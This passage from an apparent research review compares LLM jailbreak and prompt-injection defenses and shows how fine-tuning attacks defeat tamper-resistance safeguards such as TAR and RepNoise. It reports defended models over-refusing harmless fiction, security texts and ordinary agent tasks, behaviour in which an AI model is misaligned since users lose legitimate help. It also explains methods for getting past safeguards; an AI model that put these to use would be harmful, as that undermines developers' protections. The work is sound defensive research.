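| Persuasion and shifts, in separate batches | 10.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Shifts on top of persuasion (MixAT) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Training on GCG strings stopped GCG completely but left the model open to persuasion on 65% of requests. Training on persuasion had almost the opposite result. In both cases, an attacker who could try everything succeeded on 77.5% of requests. Combining the two kinds of training attack helped far more than perfecting either one. The difference between the last two rows (22.5% and 15%) is less certain. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of only 40 requests, so the difference would be three requests.

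The results here also depend on the attack's settings. PAIR attacks succeeded against R2D2 7.5% of the time in this comparison but 59.9% of the time in the one that Zou and colleagues ran.

### Coverage error and search error

The split between coverage error and search error, which Hu and colleagues proposed in February 2026, has a simple mathematical form. Let *q* be the distribution of prompts and replies in natural language and D the finite set used in training. Write R(q) for the average worst-case loss over *q*, R(D) for the average worst-case loss over D, and R̂(D) for the average loss over D under the changes that the search actually found. Then

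R(q) − R̂(D) = [R(q) − R(D)] + [R(D) − R̂(D)].

The left side is the difference between the risk a developer cares about and the risk that training measures. The first bracket is the coverage error and the second is the search error. More search steps can reduce the search error but not the coverage error.

Hu and colleagues give two examples of coverage error from earlier research: putting a request in the past tense and translating it into a language with little training data. Neither requires optimizing against a particular model. Translation changes nearly every token and usually the number of tokens. CAT keeps the number of tokens fixed and moves each embedding only slightly, so even a perfect search around an English request would not reach its Zulu translation. If D contains no Zulu requests, CAT never trains the model on inputs near that translation.

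Attacks of this kind also tend to work on many models, because developers train their models on much the same text. Hu and colleagues call such prompts data-specific and contrast them with model-specific ones, such as most GCG strings, which exploit quirks of a single network. They generated natural-sounding prompts against Llama-3-8B, and these transferred much better than GCG strings to five other models, including two with adversarial defenses.

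The boundary between the two errors depends on how large a change the search may make. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the shifts and restricted only the number of steps, to 20 for Llama-3-8B. Any prompt with the same number of tokens is then within the permitted region, so a failure to train against it is, strictly speaking, a search error. The distinction is still useful in practice, because 20 steps from a given request will not reach every rewording of it. But the same jailbreak can be a search error in one training setup and the other kind of error in another.

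### Distributional adversarial training

To reduce both errors together, Hu and colleagues developed distributional adversarial training (DAT). Its main new component is a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and replies jointly and can therefore generate prompts that might have led to a given reply. Most language models can't easily do this because they write from left to right.

DAT begins with harmful behaviors from HarmBench and, for each one, the beginning of a reply that complies. The diffusion model generates 1,000 different prompts to which this reply would be a natural answer. DAT sends each prompt to the model it is going to defend, and an automated judge scores how harmful the answer is. It keeps the 16 prompts with the most harmful answers for each behavior, or 1,600 in all. Next it shifts the embeddings of each prompt, as in CAT, to make the harmful reply more likely.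 Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the harmful reply becomes less likely and a refusal more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary conversations. The full objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λK,

where *y* is a harmful reply, *x* a prompt generated for it, L the difference between the log-probabilities of the harmful reply and the refusal, K the change in ordinary answers, and λ the weight of that penalty.

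DAT replaces a fixed list of prompts with samples from a generator, so it assumes that attackers write the kinds of prompts the generator produces. The total variation bound guarantees a small coverage error if the generated prompts are distributed almost like real prompts that lead to harmful replies, but nobody has measured how close the two distributions are. Even if they matched exactly, prompts would be weighted by how often they precede harmful text in natural language, while attackers weight prompts by whether they work.

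The tests used 100 harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench, a different collection. Besides GCG and PAIR, they included Best-of-N, which tries 1,000 versions of a request with random misspellings and capitals, and a direct attack, which samples 1,000 replies to the unchanged request. The fifth attack, Inpainting, uses a diffusion model to generate prompts for a given harmful reply. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in percent. An attack succeeds on a behavior if any of its attempts does, and "any attack" is the share of behaviors on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. The last column shows how often the model answered requests from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

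| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts, no shifts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
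| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT cut the success rate under the best of all attacks to 36%, less than half the rate for any other defense. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the rate was 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

The best evidence that the two errors are separate is the row for the model trained on generated prompts without shifts. That model did better than DAT against Inpainting, but Best-of-N succeeded against it on 88% of behaviors. Against CAT, Best-of-N never succeeded, while Inpainting succeeded on 88%. Each half of DAT therefore protects against attacks that the other half misses.

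All of these gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. The undefended Llama-3-8B answered 66.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the CAT and DAT models each answered 46.4%, so DAT's extra robustness over CAT brought no further refusals on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT and to 46.4% with DAT. Circuit Breakers seems not to increase refusals, but Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their training data, so its 67.2% is weak evidence of how it handles harmless requests in general.

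### How much of DAT's advantage depends on one attack

Inpainting determines the ranking in the table. For CAT, LAT and MixAT, the rate at which at least one attack succeeds equals the rate for Inpainting alone, so the other four attacks added no behaviors. Inpainting generates its prompts by the same method that DAT uses to generate its training prompts. The behaviors come from different collections, so DAT did not train on the test prompts themselves, but it was the only defense whose training distribution included this attack family.

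Without Inpainting, the share of behaviors on which at least one of the remaining four attacks succeeds can be roughly estimated from the published figures. It must lie between the highest of the four success rates and their sum, which gives 4% to 10% for MixAT, 8% to 18% for DAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 15% to 25% for LAT. On those attacks, DAT is no better than MixAT and probably worse. Inpainting also accounts for most of the difference between the 15% that *MixAT* reports for its method on Zephyr-7B and the 77% here, although the models and test requests differ too.

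Inpainting is still a serious threat that developers should account for, because it produces readable prompts and broke every earlier defense on at least 77% of behaviors. The results show that DAT defends against it. It is less clear whether DAT defends against other attacks, because the main tests include neither past-tense requests nor translations, the two examples that motivated the method. Testing either would have shown whether sampling from a diffusion model covers language broadly or only the part that diffusion models tend to generate.

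The quality of the training prompts mattered more than their number. Llama-3-8B resisted 46% of Inpainting attacks after training on one effective generated prompt per behavior, and 78% after training on the 16 most effective of 1,000 candidates. Training on the 16 least effective candidates gave only 39%. Hu and colleagues equalized how often the models answered harmless requests before comparing them. Training on attacks that fail even against an undefended model apparently helps little, however many of them the dataset contains.

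### Changing only the training attacks

Comparisons between defenses usually change both the training method and the training attacks. The CHASE experiment, which Markasserithodi and colleagues published in June 2026, changed only the attacks. Both versions trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. In the first stage, the model received rewards for refusing about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 disguised ones. In the second stage, it trained on the best refusals it had produced, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

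One version used disguised requests from the attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers instructed it only to rewrite a request while keeping the intent. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the refusal and one for whether the answer still served the original request, so it received no reward for a rewrite that was harmless or that the target refused. The other version used attacks collected from PAIR instead.

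The table gives the mean harmfulness score of the replies, from 0 to 1, averaged over the experiment's two collections of requests. TAP searches a tree of rewrites, and AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation.

| Test attack | Undefended | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on discovered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
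| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on the discovered attacks cut the mean score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR attacks. Training on the discovered attacks had its largest advantage against persuasion, AutoDAN and TAP, which work least like PAIR. But the model trained on PAIR attacks did far better against PAIR itself, and that gap is the widest in the table.

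The overall means understate the difference in generalization, because PAIR was new to only one of the two models. On the four families that neither model had trained on, training on the discovered attacks cut the mean score by 50.6%, while training on PAIR attacks cut it by 8.9%. The choice between the two models still depends on the mix of attacks. If a third or more of all attacks used PAIR and the rest were spread evenly over the other four families, the model trained on PAIR attacks would give less harmful replies overall.

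Neither training set contained translations, and neither helped much against them. On the JailbreakBench requests, training on PAIR attacks raised the low score for translation attacks to 0.124, a slightly larger increase than training on discovered attacks produced. Coverage error predicts this, since better attacks in English still leave other languages outside the training set.

CHASE shows that the choice of training attacks matters a great deal, but it does not show exactly why. The researchers attribute the result to the attacker's freedom to explore, which they think led it to techniques that many jailbreaks share. However, the comparison set came from a single method. The experiment did not test a mixture of PAIR, persuasion and AutoDAN attacks, which might have done as well as the discovered attacks. It also used only one base model.

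The defense also made the model less useful. The defended model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. On XSTest it answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts, including 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures but 8% of questions set in harmless contexts such as games and stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern by arguing that jailbreaks are often disguised as fiction, and cite a 2023 study in which 98% of jailbreak prompts involved some kind of pretending. But the harm to users depends on a different figure, the share of fictional requests that are jailbreaks, which may be very small.

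### What models learn from narrow training

The refusals of fiction are an example of shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a feature that happens to predict the right answer in training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, explain how this happens in defenses against prompt injection. Suppose nearly every attack in a training set comes at the end of the prompt and contains a phrase about ignoring instructions, while almost no harmless example does. The model can then separate attacks from harmless prompts by position and wording alone, and nothing in training pushes it to work out the text's purpose.

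Researchers tested two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune a model to ignore injected instructions. StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted data with special delimiters and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a reply that ignores the injection over one that obeys it. The researchers applied each defense to Llama-3 and Mistral, two families of open-weight models, and then checked whether it worsened replies to requests that contained no attack.

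They put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt to test the effect of position. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Its accuracy fell from 60% on the first questions to 5% on the second. Mistral with SecAlign left 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second unanswered.

The Llama-3 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt put the second question in the slot reserved for untrusted data, where these defenses are supposed to stop the model from following instructions. Leaving that question unanswered is close to what the model was trained to do. The Mistral results are more convincing because that prompt put both questions in the same instruction. In a further test with five questions per prompt, ordinary Mistral kept answering throughout, while the response rate of the version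 with StruQ dropped sharply from the second question on.

Li and colleagues tested for trigger words with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks. They ran these through the fine-tuned models and through five prompt guards, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts before they reach a model. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of the trigger-word prompts, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and ProtectAIv2 flagged 53.9%, compared with 13.8%. The two sets of prompts may differ in more than the trigger words, but removing those words from the same 113 prompts gives a cleaner test. ProtectAIv2's rate then fell by 30 points to 23.8%, while LakeraGuard's fell by only 11 points to 47.7%, so most of LakeraGuard's increase must have another cause. The fine-tuned models reacted less. When asked to judge whether these prompts were injections, they misclassified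 them as injections at most 12.4 points more often than the same models without the defense.

The evidence about topics is the weakest. For example, Li and colleagues report that Mistral's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions, whose subjects are far from the defenses' training data, fell from 23.3% to 10.1% with SecAlign. However, three of the four averages they give for defended models match the results of the two-question test, so the decline includes the effect of position in the prompt. When an MMLU question came first, accuracy was still a substantial 8 to 16 points lower with a defense than without one, which is a better estimate of the effect of unfamiliar subjects.

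Shortcuts can do more damage when a model acts as an agent, using tools such as a file search or a payment system to carry out a task in several steps. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 harmless office, banking, travel and messaging tasks to agents with and without these defenses. Each agent could take up to ten steps, and the software prompted it to retry after a refusal or an unusable command.

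| Model | Defense | Failed at first step | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Mistral | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

The failures at the first step are the most informative, because the agent had not yet read any outside material that could have contained an attack. It mostly produced malformed commands with StruQ and refused the task with SecAlign. In one case, the task was to find a quarterly report in a folder. The undefended agent finished in two steps. The agent with SecAlign replied that it could not work with files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so, and repeated this until it ran out of steps.

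Li and Zhao conclude that early failures trap defended agents in loops of refusal. Their figures support this for SecAlign on Mistral, which completed 1% of the tasks, but not for StruQ on Llama-3. StruQ failed at the first step on more than three quarters of the tasks and still completed 80.4% of all tasks, so it must have recovered from most of those failures. Meta SecAlign, a later version that Meta trained on Llama-3.1, mostly avoided early failures. It took a valid first step on 94.8% of tasks and completed 85.6%, about the same as the undefended Llama-3.

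A second experiment used 289 attacks that Li and Zhao had selected for getting past defenses. They chose 160 because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not, and the other 129 because they got past several defenses. Llama-3 refused 82.7% of the attacks without a defense, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. This decline follows largely from the selection, so it is weak evidence that defense training makes models less secure. The attacks that get through include encoded instructions and requests with an innocent cover story, neither of which contains the usual trigger phrases.

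The experiment also included 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation that used words such as "override" and "bypass". The overall refusal rates have the same selection problem, but the differences between topics are informative. StruQ on Llama-3 refused 21 of the 30 pieces on general topics and 22 of the 31 on security, which suggests that the words alone were enough to trigger a refusal. SecAlign refused 1 of the 30 and 14 of the 31. It had learned a narrower shortcut, which combined a trigger word with a security topic, and this most affects engineers who write about security.

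Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks to the training data, so that the model can no longer rely on position and wording to identify attacks. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear how it would affect the balance between stopping attacks and helping users.

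## Tamper resistance against changed fine-tuning settings

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to protect open-weight models against fine-tuning. Its training algorithm defines the assumed attacker distribution as a list of simulated attackers and draws from that list at every round, so readers of the paper can see exactly which attackers the developers prepared for. Other researchers then broke the defense with attackers who differed from those on the list only in details such as the order of the training examples.

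### How TAR trains against simulated attackers

At each step of fine-tuning, a program measures the model's error on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker who has downloaded a model can freely choose the data, the number of steps, the batch size, the learning rate (which scales the adjustments) and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments).

Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights and can fine-tune for roughly 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They exclude anyone who could spend a significant fraction of the computation used to train the original model, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards anyway. They also consider only fine-tuning attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined this restriction in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* by attacking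 TAR without any fine-tuning.

TAR is mainly used to suppress expert knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The researchers measured this knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, but not the material itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

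TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard called Random Mapping, which trains the model to turn text on the forbidden subject into random internal representations. This safeguard does not need to resist tampering. TAR then runs 750 rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the program draws an attacker from the list, fine-tunes the current model as that attacker would, and measures how well the attacked model predicts a separate sample of forbidden text. It then works out how the attacked weights would have to change for the attack to fail, and applies that change to the weights from before the attack. This last step is an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because calculating exactly how the starting weights influence the result of a long fine-tuning run would take too much computation.

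The objective is

min over θ of λ₁ · E[ L(attack(θ), D) ] + λ₂ · R(θ), with *attack* drawn from A,

where A is the list of training attackers, attack(θ) the weights after the attack, D the forbidden text, and L the loss that is low when the attack has failed. R is a second loss that keeps the model's predictions and internal representations on ordinary text close to what they were, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

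The researchers first chose L to make the attacker's error as large as possible, but the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They then switched to a loss that rewards the attacked model for spreading probability evenly over all possible next tokens, which amounts to guessing. As training progressed, its predictions eventually stayed even throughout the simulated attack.

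The expectation in the first term makes TAR an average-case method. Under the min-max objective for image classifiers, training includes a search for the most damaging change to each image. Each TAR attacker also optimizes, since fine-tuning is an optimization, but TAR's developers chose the fine-tuning settings in advance instead of searching for the ones that would hurt the defense most.

For biosecurity, they chose six attackers by combining three arrangements of data with two learning rates. The table compares these with the 26 attackers in the test.

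| Setting | Six training attackers | 26 test attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 64 steps | 500 steps |
| Data | Forbidden text from two sources, or ordinary text followed by forbidden text | One of those sources, ordinary text, a sequence of both, or an unseen collection |
| Optimizer | One | Four |
| Learning rate | Two values | The same two and a lower one |
| Start of the run | Always at the full learning rate | Gradual for three attackers |
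| Batch size | One | Three |
| Weights adjusted | All | All for 24 attackers, a small added set for two |

The last row refers to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that saves memory by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. None of the training attackers used it.

### The original results

In the test, TAR did far better than earlier methods for removing knowledge from a model, including RMU and LLMU, the two shown in the table. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B. The general-knowledge column gives MMLU accuracy before any attack, excluding biosecurity-related subjects.

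| Safeguard | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| Random Mapping alone | 27.3 | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

Every safeguard in the table brought biosecurity accuracy down to near chance before an attack, but only TAR kept it low afterwards. This resistance came from the simulated attacks, since Random Mapping, the same starting safeguard without them, did not keep accuracy low. TAR had similar results in the other two subjects, with accuracy after attack at 27.1% in chemical security and 28.6% in cybersecurity, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for the undefended model. The biosecurity version lost 12.6 points of general knowledge. A smaller λ₁ reduced that loss to 4.8 points but raised accuracy after attack to 39.9%.

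TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a model to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, and tested it with five attacks that used a different dataset from the one in training. After these attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model. Before any tampering, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% of the time against the ordinary model. A developer who expected most attackers to use prompts would have made the model less safe by adding this version of TAR.

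The paper's claims differ between versions. One version reports up to 28 test attackers, resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, and 31.3% biosecurity accuracy after attack. The updated results, shown above, come from 26 attackers, most of which use 500 steps.

The researchers chose many of the 26 attackers early on and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of the defense. One such attack trained the model on ordinary and forbidden text in sequence, switching once between them. When the attacks used to train the defense included nothing similar, biosecurity accuracy after this attack reached 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version to the training attacks cut that to 29.7% and the average over all 26 attackers from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 used this sequence, so average accuracy across the other 24 must have fallen by about eight points. Training against one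 attack therefore helped against others too, which is good evidence for the method. But the final score includes attacks the developers had already seen succeed and had trained against.

LoRA attacks and attacks with some unfamiliar learning rates still succeeded to varying degrees against the final version. The researchers say this shows the "current sensitivity of the method to the adversary distributions sampled during TAR training". Such failures barely change the average across attackers. If 24 attackers had left the model at 25% and the two LoRA attackers had restored all of its knowledge, the average would have been only 28.5%. Qi and colleagues make a similar criticism of the version with 28 attackers, 20 of whom fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings.

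### The same attacks with the examples reshuffled

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues downloaded the biosecurity model released with TAR and repeated three of the original attacks on it, using the original code. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps. In the original results, two of the three had failed completely and the third had restored accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which changed the order in which the model saw the training examples.

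The original figures fell within the range of the five runs, so nobody had misreported them. But for all three attacks, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% accuracy, close to that of the undefended model. One of the three attackers used the same data source, optimizer, learning rate and batch size as an attacker on the training list, but differed in the length of the run and the order of the examples.

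In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that TAR made models harder to tamper with, but that the same attack could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another.

This random variation favors the attacker, who can keep the best result and delete the rest. If a single run has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five independent runs and 89% in ten. Repeated runs can also stay within TAR's threat model, since five runs of 1,000 steps total 5,000 steps, the upper end of the range that Tamirisa and colleagues considered reasonable for an attacker.

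They investigated the discrepancy and found that the data-loading software had ignored the seeds they set and used a default one, so every order of examples in the test had already occurred in training. The assumed attacker distribution therefore included a particular shuffling of the data, a detail that threat models would normally omit. After they fixed the software, resistance was consistent across different orders for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. The updated results average three runs of each attack, which better estimates what one attempt achieves but understates what an attacker can achieve with three.

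### Other programs and other settings

The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues changed more than the seed. They first replaced the fine-tuning program written for the TAR experiments with a widely used public one, which made the attacks more consistent and more successful. They then took one of the three original attacks and changed only how the learning rate rose at the start and fell later. The original version had sometimes failed, but the new one always restored most of the model's biosecurity accuracy. They also confirmed that LoRA largely defeats the safeguard, as the original results had indicated.

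RepNoise, a defense that Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, failed in much the same way. It contains no simulated attackers. Its loss has the form

L(ordinary text) − α · L(harmful answers) + β · N,

where L is the usual prediction error, N measures how far the internal representations of harmful questions and answers are from random noise, and α and β are weights. Training therefore makes harmful answers less likely and their representations more random, in the hope that fine-tuning will find nothing left to build on. The developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. They tested three learning rates and acknowledged that higher ones could break the defense.

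The original test had no randomness because the code kept the examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely next token. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and changed nothing else. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The attacks succeeded more consistently with the public fine-tuning program.

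RepNoise was also sensitive to its test conditions, although it was trained without a list of attackers. Its assumed attacker distribution came from the tests, which covered a few learning rates, one program and one order of examples. If developers adjust a method until it passes a certain set of tests, those tests can influence the result much as a list of attackers used in training would.

All of these failures occurred within the named class of attacks. The threat models for TAR and RepNoise both covered fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights, and Qi and colleagues mostly kept to the conditions under which the developers had claimed resistance. A class such as "fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps" contains an enormous number of combinations of data, order, optimizer, learning rate and software, and six attackers cover very few of them. This is the same coverage error as in the earlier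 examples, but among fine-tuning settings rather than prompts.

### Why an abrupt start mattered

Qi and colleagues compared attacks that TAR resisted with their own. In the first few steps of the resisted attacks, the calculated adjustments to the weights were enormous, and the model's error shot up. The researchers suspect that these adjustments damaged the model too badly for the rest of the run to repair. When the attack began with small adjustments, most of this surge disappeared and the error fell smoothly to nearly zero.

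All six biosecurity attackers on the training list began at the full learning rate. A model that collapses under an abrupt start defeats all of them, so training could meet the objective without finding a more general solution. The developers had noticed a similar shortcut when they tried to maximize the attacker's error, and they changed the loss to avoid it. The new loss produced lasting resistance within the simulated attacks, and in one test the attacker's error stayed high for 1,000 steps. But an early collapse could also produce that result, since a badly damaged model keeps making errors for a long time.

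Consistent with this explanation, Tamirisa and colleagues note in the original paper that when biosecurity accuracy stayed low after an attack, general knowledge was low as well. If the safeguard had removed only the dangerous knowledge, fine-tuning should have left the rest of the model mostly intact. The researchers consider the damage acceptable because preserving the model is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable if each attacker has only one attempt. But someone who has the weights works on a copy, can see at once that it no longer produces sensible text, and can start again with different settings.

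The knowledge also seems to have remained in the model. Fine-tuning the TAR model only on text that it was supposed to retain restored much of its biosecurity accuracy. Qi and colleagues conclude that TAR hides the knowledge rather than erasing it. This evidence is slightly weakened because the developers had drawn that text from a collection filtered for relevance to biology, so it may have taught the model something useful for the test. The evidence for RepNoise is clearer, because fine-tuning on 100 harmless questions and answers was enough to restore most of the model's tendency to answer harmful ones, and those examples could hardly have taught it the content.

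The test format can also hide knowledge. The first released TAR model scored near 25% on biosecurity questions when researchers read off which answer letter it rated most likely. It scored above 45%, with no change to its weights, when they asked the same questions in its normal chat format and looked for the answer in its full reply. The developers traced this weakness to forbidden material that had slipped into the data for preserving ordinary abilities. They cleaned the data and released a second model without this weakness.

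### What ordinary users lose

The original paper mainly used accuracy on multiple-choice questions to measure how much the biosecurity safeguard degraded the model. Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on both releases and found much larger losses. The first four rows of the table give scores for useful abilities, and the last two give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

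| Test | Undefended | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

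The TAR models' loss of about ten points on MMLU did little to indicate that their mathematics performance had collapsed. The models often produced nonsense when they had to write at length, but a multiple-choice test can't detect this because each answer is a single letter. They also answered more harmful requests on subjects other than biosecurity, possibly because training on biosecurity had weakened the refusals that the original model had learned. An attacker interested in those subjects would have found the protected model easier to misuse.

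The second release was safer than the first when used with the chat format, but it answered harmless biology questions less coherently. Qi and colleagues asked 100 such questions, including what microbiology is, and used another language model to score how unpredictable the replies were as English. Garbled text scores high. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first release 5.0 and the second 16.4.

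Defenders also need to leave room for legitimate fine-tuning. The developers tested this by training the biosecurity model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But if a legitimate user's data happened to include forbidden material, the safeguard might treat the training run as an attack and ruin the model.

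Qi and colleagues concede that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, and they credit both groups with early progress on a hard problem. The size of that benefit depends on who the attackers are. TAR may stop a person who copies a basic fine-tuning script, runs it once and gives up when the result is nonsense. A more persistent attacker needs a few extra runs. If the model's weights are open, TAR can hold off even the first kind of attacker only until someone else succeeds, because that person can post the altered weights for others to download.

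### Searching for the attacker's best settings

If resistance depends so heavily on settings, a fair test has to let the attacker search for effective settings. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built such a test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had strengthened with defenses including TAR, LAT and Circuit Breakers.

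The test includes nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to see whether ordinary users might remove safeguards by accident. Three fine-tune it on harmful data, one by adjusting all the weights, one with LoRA and one in another language. Another three combine harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques, so that the model learns to comply when a request has a certain form. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights. For each model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose the next one. Across 21 models, this made 7,560 trials.

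The researchers scored replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a graded harmfulness measure like the one in the CHASE experiment. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. Without this requirement, the search sometimes chose settings that made the model answer any request but left it unable to answer well. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro without it. The requirement represents an attacker who wants competent help. It also makes the attack harder, so high harmfulness scores under it are stronger evidence of a real weakness.

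For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning that pits the model's tendency to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Its average score was 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful data.

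TAR reduced the worst StrongREJECT score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT gives low marks to vague or incoherent replies, part of the apparent protection may reflect a less capable model, though the scores don't show how much.

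Another defense, CRL, which extends Circuit Breakers, offers some protection against careless users but almost none against deliberate attackers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model defended with CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues also built their own defended models by applying seven methods, including TAR and CRL, to three base models. Most of the methods made little difference to the average score after malicious attacks. Their version of TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

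The experiments tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, not attempts to keep a model ignorant by filtering its pretraining data. There were few tests on larger models, but they support the same conclusion. With 30 trials and only 64 harmful examples, LoRA attacks raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A search of 40 trials also covers only a sample of the possible settings, so a persistent attacker could find better ones.

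### Defenses tuned to a weak attacker

In the same work, Hossain and colleagues also varied the assumed attacker. Researchers had designed several of the defenses with weaker attacks in mind, so testing them against strong ones might seem unfair. Hossain and colleagues therefore created a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. They searched for the settings that made this attack most effective on each undefended model, then for the defense settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak attack and the best strong attack on each defended model.

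The researchers tuned Booster, a defense that tries to reduce the effect of harmful training steps, and another implementation of TAR. Tuning often helped against the weak attack. It lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 with Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 with TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With Booster on Llama-3-8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of the six cases. Against the strong attack, every defended model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

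The defenses could be made to work against the attacker the researchers tuned them for, but the benefit did not extend to an attacker with more steps and more harmful data. The weaker attacker is realistic when a company sells fine-tuning, because the company can limit the number of steps and screen customers' data. A score of 0.07 could be valuable in that setting, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot impose either limit.

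### Thousands of steps or several hundred

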